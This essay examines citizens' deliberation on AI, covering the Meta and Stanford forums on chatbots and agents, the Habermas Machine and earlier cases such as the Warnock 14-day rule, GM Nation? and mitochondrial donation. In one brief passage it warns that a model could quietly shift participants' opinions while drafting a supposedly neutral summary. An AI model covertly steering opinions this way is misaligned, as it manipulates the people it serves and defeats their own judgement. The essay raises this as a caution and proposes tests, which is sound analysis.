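About half of the German shift and over a third of the American one also occurred among control participants, who had stayed at home. Without that comparison, the German and American results would look almost identical.

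In Spain, the largest effect was a 0.99-point rise in support for AI using past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete them. In Germany, it was a 1.01-point rise in support for AI relying mainly on the user's national organisations as sources. The German figure is less impressive because about half of it reflects an unexplained fall in the control group.

Many opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues found no significant effect in any country on support for making chatbots inoffensive by default. Support ranged across countries from 61% to 68% before the event and from 66% to 73% after it. They also found no significant effect on support for letting chatbots use people's online activity, with or without permission. After the event, between 73% and 78% of participants wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, and the one significant effect on that question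 was a small fall in Germany.

The researchers compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, though most effects were too small to detect. The researchers used t-tests, which treat people as independent, so a few of the 30 might disappear in an analysis that accounted for the discussion groups.

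A rise in support can overstate how many people changed their minds. Among Americans, the share who wanted a chatbot with an entertaining personality to refuse unrelated questions rose from 43% to 58%. But the share answering "don't know" fell from 24% to 13%, so many of the new supporters may have formed an opinion for the first time. In Spain, the share who wanted human-like chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, but the published comparison with the controls omits that question. The comparison does show a significant rise in Spanish support for a similar proposal, on human-like chatbots whose users know they are talking to a chatbot.

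### Later forums on AI agents

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The 887 participants, who were compared with about 1,000 controls, considered 19 proposals about how agents should interact with people and how far they should personalise their behaviour. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants were positive about agents but wanted to control them. They preferred agents that ask before remembering a user's habits to agents that remember them by default, and were uneasy about agents completing tasks without telling the user.

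The same summary gives few figures for individual proposals but describes changes in general attitudes. Participants became more likely to think that AI makes people creative and saves companies time, and less likely to think that it relieves loneliness. In Turkey, the share who had used AI tools rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 71% to 83% in India but only from 63% to 64% in South Africa.

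Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a third forum in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get approval before the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab's summary gives participants' views at the end of the forum, but not how far opinion on each proposal had moved or which proposals saw no change.

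The results of a single forum are hard to interpret in isolation, as the attitudes of American participants show. In 2023, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% over the weekend. In the 2025 industry forum, it rose from 38% to 47%, so the second group finished less favourable than the first had started. Some of this gap could be due to chance because the samples were different. Still, whatever happened between the forums seems to have lowered opinion of AI by more than a weekend of discussion raised it.

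Meta lists another forum from November 2025, on wearable devices, with 550 participants from the same two countries. It covered how expectations of privacy change as such devices spread and who should set the rules. The Stanford lab has announced an industry forum for 2026 with more companies.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a poll the lab held a month before the two corporate forums. It concerned Colorado's consumer AI law, which regulates systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. If people switched sides at the rates in the invented example, the margin of error would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado, even before allowing for the discussion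 groups, so an 8-point effect would be indistinguishable from chance in both.

### What the sponsor decides

Meta chose the four countries in the 2023 forum and worked on the event with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that says it designed and delivered the event. An advisory committee vetted the briefing. In 2025 outside organisations vetted the briefing, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. Some of these reviewers also served as expert panellists, and the Collective Intelligence Project had also advised the companies on the forum.

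These arrangements make crude bias unlikely, and some results were inconvenient for a company that collects data. For example, opposition among Americans to using conversations without telling people rose from 36% to 52%. The sponsor has more influence over the agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* describes the topics as questions "the AI industry is considering". A company that has decided to build agents wants to know what controls people would like on them, and has little reason to ask whether it should build them.

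Sponsors also interpret the results. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the findings as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI". Stanford's researchers give more weight to participants' wish to actively choose what an agent remembers. Both descriptions fit the answers, but they could lead a product team to quite different conclusions. After the 2025 forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said the public's views underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas".

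When Meta announced the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing them would let other companies, researchers and governments benefit. After criticism from stakeholders, Meta later promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers who evaluate the data, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Independent analysis would be valuable because the people who run the forums have written most of the reports on them so far. The lab's interests are also sometimes close to the industry's. In July 2026 it invited companies and researchers to a symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, whose topics included ways to overcome obstacles to adoption.

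Participants usually leave these forums more favourable to AI, a result that suits the companies funding them. A Norwegian poll suggests that company funding does not fully explain the shift. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants became more supportive overall after discussing the use of AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and make parole decisions. The study had a control group and public funding from the Research Council of Norway (funder named in NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*). Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu were among the researchers, so the Norwegian and company-funded results share a method and some of its designers.

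Arnesen and colleagues present the result as experimental support for a link between knowledge and approval, which goes a little too far. The participants learned about AI, but they also spent hours with strangers and questioned experts, and any of these could have changed their minds. A third group that only read the briefing would help separate the effect of information from that of discussion. The finding also concerns three specific uses of AI by a government that Norwegians generally trust, so it does not contradict Tully, Longoni and Appel's finding that people with less AI literacy are more receptive to using it.

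### The Habermas Machine

Stanford's software manages a discussion but does not contribute to its content. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does contribute, by writing a group's common position. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through reasoning if they discuss matters freely and as equals.

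Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. Each member of a small group writes a few sentences on a question of public policy.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the most promising drafts.
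4. Members read a draft and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, the selection runs again, and members choose between the results.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. In one comparison, a member of each group acted as mediator and also wrote statements for the group. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and on average rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, members' views had moved closer together. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

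A 56% preference is a modest advantage for the machine, and the human mediators were ordinary participants without professional training. A skilled facilitator would do much more than write a summary, such as noticing that someone has stopped talking or asking for evidence. The machine also does not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that nobody could ever verify a slowdown in AI development, it may write a polished statement that repeats their mistake.

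Members also write only to the machine and never talk to one another. This avoids interruptions and allows thousands of groups to run at once. But it removes the experience of having to answer someone who disagrees, which supporters of deliberation usually consider valuable in itself.

Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms while still reflecting the majority view. This matters for someone like Leila, whose objection about consent could easily be left out of a summary of expected deaths. But such a statement might still not satisfy her, because a sentence such as "safety and progress must be balanced" treats her concern as one more thing to weigh, which is what she objects to.

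Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a system that finds points on which otherwise divided people agree. GPT-4 turns these points into policy clauses, which experts and members of the public revise before a final vote. The human revision is a useful safeguard because a model can change the meaning of an agreement when rewriting it as a rule.

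More recently, researchers have studied how people respond to AI in a deliberation. In one survey experiment, people were less willing to join a discussion led by AI than one led by a human, and expected it to be of lower quality. Those who saw AI as risky were more reluctant. This could be a serious problem for an AI-led deliberation on the pace of AI, since the people most worried might stay away. In Finland, researchers ran a randomised experiment in spring 2026 to measure how AI tools affected participants' knowledge, attitudes and perceptions of the discussion's quality. Meta is also working with the Stanford lab on using AI to identify themes in live discussions.

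The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are another reason for caution about AI-written summaries. A model that can shift opinions when told to could also shift them while drafting a "neutral" summary, and participants might not notice. Organisers could test for this by having two models from different companies summarise the same opinions, or by asking participants to mark any claim in the summary that none of them made.

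### From a changed opinion to a better one

Fishkin's method shows that opinions changed, and a control group makes it likely that the event caused the change. It is harder to tell whether the opinions improved. Ársælsson and Gastil, in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, describe good deliberation as weighing claims, evidence and different value priorities. A participant could move from 4 to 7 on a scale after weighing all of these, or because a charming, enthusiastic member of her group swayed her.

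Some changes in opinion look like improvements. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who wanted chatbots to announce that they are bots with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and in Spain it fell from 22% to 6%, while support for occasional reminders grew. Participants probably realised that constant announcements would be irritating. But this judgement relies on common sense about chatbots, and nobody has comparable common sense about superintelligence.

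Chang and colleagues asked participants five factual questions before and after deliberation. The share who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is (a false or made-up output) rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the United States. Participants made less progress on how the technology works. The share who could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work rose from 30% to 37% in the United States and fell slightly in Brazil. The share of American participants who knew what kind of data large language models learn from rose from 20% to 24%. Participants in the 2024 forum also gained understanding but still had difficulty with the technical parts.

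The published knowledge figures do not include the control group, some of whom might have improved just by looking up the answers. People can give sensible views about privacy without knowing what a model trains on, but that knowledge would matter more for judging, for example, whether a company could detect dangerous behaviour in a test.

A briefing that lists three arguments for a proposal and three against it can still be unbalanced, because the arguments may differ greatly in strength and the list leaves out any the writers did not think of. Having people who disagree with each other vet the briefing reduces the problem. Organisers could measure the remaining bias by giving half of the groups a briefing written by supporters of a slowdown and the other half one written by opponents, with each side allowed to correct the other's factual errors. If the two halves ended up with very different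 opinions, the poll results would reflect the briefings as much as the public's considered judgement.

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from opt-in panels for the 2023 forum. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part and 3,974 were invited, but only 1,545 attended. The organisers drew the controls from the people who had expressed interest, so interest alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But 61% of those invited dropped out, compared with 26% of the controls, so the people who remained in the two groups could differ in other ways.

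In Germany, participants and controls clearly differed before any discussion, with significant differences on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. On whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, participants began at 3.77 and controls at 4.83. Participants then rose to 4.31 while the controls hardly moved, and Chang and colleagues count the whole rise as an effect of the forum. Some of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of a group with an unusually low first score to score closer to average the next time. Chang and colleagues also describe the results as generalisable to each country's population, which is too confident for a sample with these losses.

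Attrition was also high in a national deliberation on AI in India. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. If 60% of those 271 supported a proposal, support in the whole group could be anywhere between 29% and 81%, depending on what the other 299 thought. The extremes are unlikely, but weighting by age and education cannot show where in that range the true figure lies.

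*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative. Residents discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

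The Colorado groups were politically uniform and had no balanced briefing or experts. Deliberative polls mix people at random, and participants answer the final survey individually and need not agree. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 deliberative polls and found little sign that groups routinely became more extreme or simply followed their more advantaged members. Fishkin invented the method, so a test by a critic would carry more weight, but the contrast with Colorado is plausible. The Habermas Machine needs closer examination on this point because it is designed to produce agreement.

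Some researchers have tried to measure the quality of reasoning directly. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Simon Niemeyer and colleagues (2024) asked participants in 19 forums to rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. They then compared every pair of participants, on the premise that the more two people agree about the considerations, the more they should agree about the policies. A group scores higher when these two levels of agreement match more closely across all pairs.

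Ruth and Owen, for example, give different weight to future people, so it makes sense that they disagree about the slowdown. If Ruth adopted Owen's view of future people but still opposed the slowdown for the same reasons as before, her two views would match less well. Agreement alone doesn't raise the score, so a group that stayed divided could still score well.

Consistency scores rose in most of the 19 forums. They rose more when organisers had first spent time helping members work together as a group, especially on complex issues. This is the best reply to the complaint that deliberation merely changes opinions without improving them, and offers some support for trusting ordinary people with a subject as complicated as AI. However, consistent views can still be wrong. If a briefing omitted future generations, members could become perfectly consistent without considering them. The before-and-after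 surveys in Meta's forums measure neither this kind of consistency nor whether participants justify their claims, which is one of Reber's indicators.

### Extinction, superintelligence and machine consciousness

None of the proposals in the 2023 forum concerned extinction, superintelligence or machine consciousness, and Stanford's and Meta's accounts of the later forums on agents do not mention these subjects. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Colorado and Norwegian polls were about automated decisions affecting individuals.

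The 2023 forum came closest to discussing machine consciousness when it took up human-like chatbots and romance. Participants considered whether a lonely user might be deceived. The forum did not ask them whether the chatbot might have feelings, and none of its proposals reflected the view that it did.

The answers show people consistently applying a moral principle, that of consent. After deliberation, 71% of Americans opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible without informing the user, but 52% supported it if the user knew. Consent made a similar difference to opinions on the use of personal data. Leila could point out that AI companies also expose the public to risk, and ask why this doesn't require people's consent when a chatbot remembering their conversations does. Requiring consent to such risks would be a natural proposal for a future forum, although nobody can opt out of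 a global risk as they can opt out of a chatbot's memory.

Fishkin's method could include such questions with few changes. Participants might rate a five-year slowdown, rate it again on the assumption that it delayed important cures, and say how low the risk of extinction would have to be before they would let development continue at full speed. The probability of catastrophe would be the hardest part of the briefing, because experts disagree enormously about it. Giving all participants the same figure could decide the result before anyone had spoken. The organisers could instead randomly assign groups different estimates and measure how much participants' final judgements depended on the estimate they had read.

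## Public deliberation on earlier technologies

Meta's forums were based on the assumption that companies would build chatbots and agents. In Britain, Denmark and the United States, people have discussed more basic questions about other technologies, such as whether scientists may experiment on human embryos and whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Some of these discussions took place before the technology existed, while others began when there was already a national debate about it.

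### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why it is hard to decide about a technology at the right time. While it is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they don't know what it will do: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once they know, businesses and daily habits depend on it, which makes it harder to change.

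In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars off its streets, but nobody could have foreseen smog and sprawling suburbs. By the time people understood these effects, many lived in those suburbs and could only get to work by car.

More research before launch helps only up to a point, because some of the facts regulators want do not exist yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only when people build products with it, use them on a large scale and come to rely on them.

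Collingridge favoured decisions that people could later correct at a reasonable cost. Others concluded that the public should take part early, while designs and budgets can still change and few people have careers or money at stake. After long political fights over nuclear energy and genetically modified foods, officials also hoped early discussion would prevent similar fights.

The obvious objection to early public engagement is that participants know little about the technology and have to discuss guesses. But they can still influence it, whereas a panel held later knows a great deal and may have little left to decide.

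### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF also allowed human embryos to exist in a laboratory with no prospect of being born. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee to recommend what the law should allow, and appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair it.

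The committee's 16 members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Ministers chose the members and the public took part only by writing in, so the committee was not a mini-public. It received evidence from around 300 experts and organisations, along with 695 letters and submissions from the public. It never published this evidence, and *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that nobody can trace how the evidence influenced the recommendations.

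The people who gave evidence disagreed completely about the embryo's moral status. Some thought it had the same right to life as a child, and others thought it was a collection of cells. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) reached a limit on research roughly like this:

1. Members declined to say when a person begins to exist. They held that this looks like a question of fact but is partly a moral judgement, and asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo.
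2. They agreed that the embryo should have a "special status". The law should give it some protection, though not necessarily as much as a child.
3. Most of them thought this protection could give way to research on infertility and inherited disease, if the researchers had a licence and could not use animals or other material instead.
4. Research then needed a time limit. Biology did not supply one, since development is continuous, but members thought that only a precise limit would calm public anxiety.

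Various bodies had proposed limits, each tied to something that happens in the embryo.

| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Who favoured a limit here |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11–13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | Just before the primitive streak appears | British Medical Association |
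| 17 | Early development of the nervous system begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22–23, less a few days for safety | The tube that becomes the spinal cord starts to close | People who thought only pain mattered |

The committee set the limit at 14 days. The primitive streak, a heap of cells, appears on about day 15, and identical twins cannot form after that stage. Until then, one embryo may still become two people, so it is hard to regard the embryo as one particular person. The limit was also close to the end of implantation, so people who preferred that stage as the limit could accept 14 days.

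This reasoning depends on the premise that becoming an individual matters morally. Someone who cares only about pain would have no reason to set the limit so early, and someone who thinks the potential to become a person is enough to protect an embryo would not allow the research at all. Choosing an exact day was also practical, because an inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records much more easily than an embryo's moral status. Warnock later explained that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

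The compromise was not neutral either, because a time limit fits best with gradualism, the view that an embryo gains moral status as it develops, which *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* says accords with most people's intuitions. In a House of Lords debate on the report, the Marquess of Reading insisted that experiments could be justified only by "the nature of the human embryo itself" (Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*). He had a point, since a committee that allows researchers to destroy an embryo on day 13 has assumed that the embryo is not yet a person with a full right to life, even if its members never say so.

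Three members opposed all experiments on embryos. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee split nine to seven on creating them. The three who opposed all experiments accepted the phrase "special status" but took it to mean that nobody should deliberately destroy something with the potential to become a person, so members shared the phrase while disagreeing about its meaning. It may still have been useful, because even these three wanted a licensing body and criminal penalties for handling embryos without permission.

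Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for longer. The committee's proposed regulator became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Many other countries adopted some version of the limit or took it into account, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

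The rule barely restricted researchers while they could not keep embryos alive for 14 days. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that some commentators began to question it once researchers could grow embryos for up to 13 days. In 2024 the HFEA recommended a 28-day limit, which would require a change in the law (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (February 2026), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, announced that a mini-public of more than 100 people would deliberate on the rule, a question that 16 appointed people considered in the 1980s.

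The three dissenters warned in 1984 that any limit would erode. They may turn out to be right, but the limit has been law for 36 years, so the erosion they predicted has not come quickly.

### The Danish consensus conferences

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body with close ties to parliament, held its first consensus conference, where ordinary citizens gave advice on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Unlike most citizens' panels, a consensus conference has to produce recommendations that all its members can accept. The board then helps take these to parliament, the press and the public. By 2011 it had held more than 20 conferences, with citizens chosen by lot, according to the online encyclopedia Participedia.

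The board sometimes acted early in a technology's development. Marris and Joly point out that in 1987 gene technology was still at an early stage, and people still had choices to make about it. *Consensus Conferences* explains that, in the usual model, preparations began several months before parliament had to address an issue. The panel's report could therefore reach politicians before they had made up their minds. After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals as part of a research programme.

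The conference on gene therapy, held in Copenhagen in September 1995, shows how broad the questions could be. The panel had to consider whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. The organisers also asked how people's view of themselves and of disease might change as doctors made more and more "adjustments" to the body (Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*).

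These conferences also had weaknesses. Requiring a text that everyone can accept may hide a minority's objection or encourage vague wording. The board's link to the state gave it an audience but also made it vulnerable, and the government dissolved it in 2011. Blok (2007) notes in *Experts on public trial* that little empirical research has examined the conferences, although people often describe them as a hallmark of Danish democracy. The 1987 decision followed the panel's report, but this does not prove that the report caused it.

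### GM Nation? and the people who chose to take part

In 2003, when genetically modified (GM) crops were already controversial in Britain, the government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow them commercially. An independent board chaired by Professor Malcolm Grant ran the debate. Anyone could attend a public meeting or give their views on a paper or online feedback form.

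The UK public debate on GM crops drew about 37,000 forms, and respondents were overwhelmingly hostile to the crops. 54% said they never wanted to see them grown in the UK, and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. These figures come from *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a report on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against the crops.

The researchers who evaluated the debate doubted that the forms represented the public. They commissioned the polling company MORI to interview 1,363 people just after the debate ended, and only 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Self-selection could easily explain the difference. If 36% of people oppose GM food, and they are just over twice as likely as everyone else to send in a form, they will send in 54% of the forms.

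The figures are not fully comparable, because one concerns growing crops and the other food. The rest of the public was not enthusiastic either. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% of respondents thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, although 56% agreed that the crops could benefit people in developing countries. Many people seem to have been both worried and hopeful, which is hard to see in a single figure for opposition.

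Grant's board had expected this problem and, as a separate check, recruited ten discussion groups that excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the GM controversy or involvement in it. Each group met at the beginning of the debate and again at the end, as The Open University describes. The first meeting could show how the wider public differed from the people who came to the open meetings, and the second whether views changed after people had learned more.

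The board concluded that the general population would prefer caution and that GM crops should not go ahead without further trials, firm regulation and clear benefits to society (FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003)). Unlike the answer of "never" on most of the forms, this position included conditions that a government could act on.

The board also found that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the issue. Under the deficit model, more information should have reduced opposition. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) treats this hardening as an effect of understanding, but people who already disliked the crops may have chosen to find out more. The recruited groups reduce this problem but do not remove it, and there were only ten of them, with no control group.

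A House of Commons committee called the UK's public debate on genetic modification (GM) "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight" deadline (*Conduct of the GM public debate*, TSO, 2003). The government's economic and scientific reviews and the results of its large field trials came too late to inform the discussion.

Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, promised not to ignore the findings (Just Food). In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, under conditions, and refused GM beet and oilseed rape. The company behind the maize abandoned it within weeks. This outcome was largely consistent with the caution that the board had reported, but the field trials had also found that growing the beet and oilseed rape harmed wildlife, so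 ministers might have made the same decision without the public debate.

### Discussing a technology that did not exist

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 was about human enhancement, the use of technology to give healthy people abilities they would not otherwise have. Six American universities recruited 74 people through advertisements and paid them $500 each (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). Participants met locally for two weekends and joined the other sites online for nine two-hour sessions, in which they could question experts, including one philosopher. Each site then wrote its own report.

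Since there were no products to examine, the 61-page briefing included six short pieces of fiction. Scientists had checked that the technology in them was plausible. One described a brain chip that supplies information while its owner sleeps. In another, police track people through traces of DNA in the sewers. A third described a prison without bars, where crossing a boundary releases drugs inside the prisoner's body that first make him dizzy, then sedate him and finally kill him.

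Participants could say what they would want if any of this happened, which is a question about values, without having to predict whether it would. Participants at all six sites wanted effective regulation and better public information, and those at five wanted research on treating disease to take priority over enhancement. Those at four sites asked for ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, and those at three wanted people to have the right to refuse enhancement.

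| View of the technologies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |

The share who thought the benefits were greater doubled, but mainly because more people formed an opinion. Among those with an opinion, that share fell from 51% to 47%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 13% to 29%.

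On another question, however, 82% were at least somewhat certain before the forum that the benefits of enhancing human abilities would exceed the risks. Some of them must also have said, at about the same time, that they had no opinion on the enhancement technologies themselves. Anyone consulting the public about a hypothetical technology can expect answers like these at the start.

The fiction makes the objection to early engagement more specific, because the technology it describes may be plausible but still very unlikely. Eighteen years later, nobody can buy a chip that teaches them things overnight. The details of a story can also steer opinion. People may have disliked the prison because of the fatal dose, and might have accepted a version that only sent the prisoner to sleep. Organisers could have tested this by giving some sites a milder story.

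Some of the recommendations would still be useful if all six stories were wrong. For example, a right to refuse enhancement applies to a brain chip, a drug or something nobody has imagined. But recommendations that fit every possible future tend to be general, and "effective regulation" gives officials little practical guidance.

The Warnock Committee had dealt with speculation differently, deciding to respond only to what it knew and could realistically foresee. Some people feared that scientists would one day grow a baby entirely in a laboratory. The committee could reply that the 14-day limit already ruled this out, without guessing when the technique might arrive. Its forecasts were less reliable. It thought testing embryos for genetic defects was unlikely to be feasible "for some considerable time", but doctors reported the first pregnancies after such tests in 1990.

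The 74 participants were not typical Americans. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of the population, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the population. There was no control group. Hamlett and colleagues found little sign that people had bowed to group pressure, based partly on the fact that about 90% agreed that their site's report reflected their own preferences. This suggests that few people went along with the report reluctantly, but people whose preferences had shifted to match their group's would also have agreed.

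The forum's greatest weakness was its separation from policymaking. Recruiters had told people that it would produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* explains that it had no formal or direct link to their decisions. According to Participedia, the organisers presented the results to policymakers, researchers and journalists in Washington in late 2008. By the end of the forum, participants felt more competent to discuss such issues but less able to affect what happened.

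### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause serious disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. Scientists had developed the technique in the laboratory, but British law did not allow doctors to use it in treatment.

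The government separated questions of safety and ethics. An expert panel reviewed safety, found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe and asked for more experiments. On ethics, the Nuffield Council published a report in June 2012, before the public consultation began, so that people would have the ethical considerations in front of them (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*). The Council concluded that the treatment would be ethical if further research proved it safe and effective and if families had proper information and support. Publishing the report first probably improved the discussion, though a conclusion from a respected body may also have influenced it.

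The HFEA then consulted the public in five ways. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, give the numbers.

| Part of the consultation | People who took part |
|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, each meeting more than once | About 30 in each city |
| Survey of a representative sample | 979 |
| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 53 and 39 |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses |
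| Discussion with patients and others affected by the disease | 7 |

This combination avoided the main problem of GM Nation?, because the recruited participants were part of the design and not just a check on the volunteers. The open questionnaire attracted organised responses. FIAMC, an international federation of Catholic doctors, published points for people to consider when answering each question. This was not improper, and such help may let someone with a religious objection to the treatment express it better. But a count of the responses partly measures which groups were well organised, so the questionnaire is more useful for finding arguments than for estimating how common each view was, which the survey does better.

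In March 2013 the HFEA told the government that it had found broad public support for mitochondria replacement. That July the government largely accepted the HFEA's advice, while recognising that many respondents had significant ethical reservations (Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria Replacement* (2013)). It then consulted on draft regulations, and Parliament approved the final version in 2015.

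Watermeyer and Rowe judged the project a success, especially the workshops, but wrote that they could "only infer" that it had improved the government's ability to make an informed decision. The HFEA and the government's public dialogue programme, which had funded the consultation, also commissioned the evaluation. Some participants in Cardiff doubted that their views would make any difference.

### Timing, ethics and someone to receive the answer

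| Process | State of the technology | Place of ethics | Link to a decision-maker | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock Committee | IVF worked; embryo research was new | Central, with a philosopher in the chair | Ministers commissioned it | 14-day limit and a regulator, 1990 |
| Danish conferences | Sometimes very early | Part of the panel's question | A permanent body reported to parliament | In 1987, no funding for gene technology in animals |
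| GM Nation? | Crops close to commercial use | Mixed with health, the environment and trust | The government promised to respond | One crop approved in principle, two refused |
| 2008 forum | Mostly imaginary | Throughout, with a philosopher among the experts | None | A presentation in Washington |
| Mitochondrial donation | Ready in the laboratory, illegal in the clinic | The main subject | Ministers asked for advice and Parliament had to vote | Legal in 2015 |

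The mitochondrial case came closest to escaping Collingridge's dilemma. People could discuss a real technique that scientists had studied, and no clinics or patients yet depended on it because the law already prohibited its use. The prohibition also meant that families who hoped for a healthy child had to wait years.

AI developers mostly work under the opposite rule, which lets them train and release a system unless a law stops them. By the time the public has a real system to discuss, many people may already be using it. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted to reverse this rule. One argument for reversing it is that a citizens' assembly would have something definite to discuss while it was still easy to refuse. Ruth would point out that the delay might again harm patients.

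In these cases, a few people and organisations provided most of the useful philosophical knowledge, including Warnock, the Nuffield Council and the philosopher who answered questions in 2008. This is close to Reber's idea of building ethical questions into the process. The Warnock Committee's most useful philosophical contribution was to replace a question that nobody could settle with one that lawmakers could answer. A panel on machine consciousness could try the same by asking how companies should treat a system that might be able to suffer. A limit as durable as the 14-day rule would also have to be based on something about AI systems that an inspector can count.

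### What would have happened anyway

The Warnock Committee shows that people who disagree about moral status can agree on some rules. Because it is a single case, it cannot show how often such agreement happens, or that the committee was necessary for the law that followed.

*Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* recounts that an American government board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. The British Medical Association favoured the same limit. Without the British committee, Parliament might still have adopted it on the doctors' advice, but it might also have banned embryo research altogether, or argued until the 1990s and done nothing. The United States never put its board's limit into law. The British committee could explain the difference, but so could the two countries' different abortion politics or the way their legislatures work.

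Another possibility is that governments follow public advice only when they like it. British ministers commissioned the consultation on mitochondrial donation, heard that the public broadly supported the technique and legalised it. That sequence alone doesn't show whether the consultation changed their minds, gave them the confidence to do what they already wanted or had no effect. The best evidence of influence would be a case in which ministers changed their plans after the public advised something different, preferably with documents that recorded their reasons.

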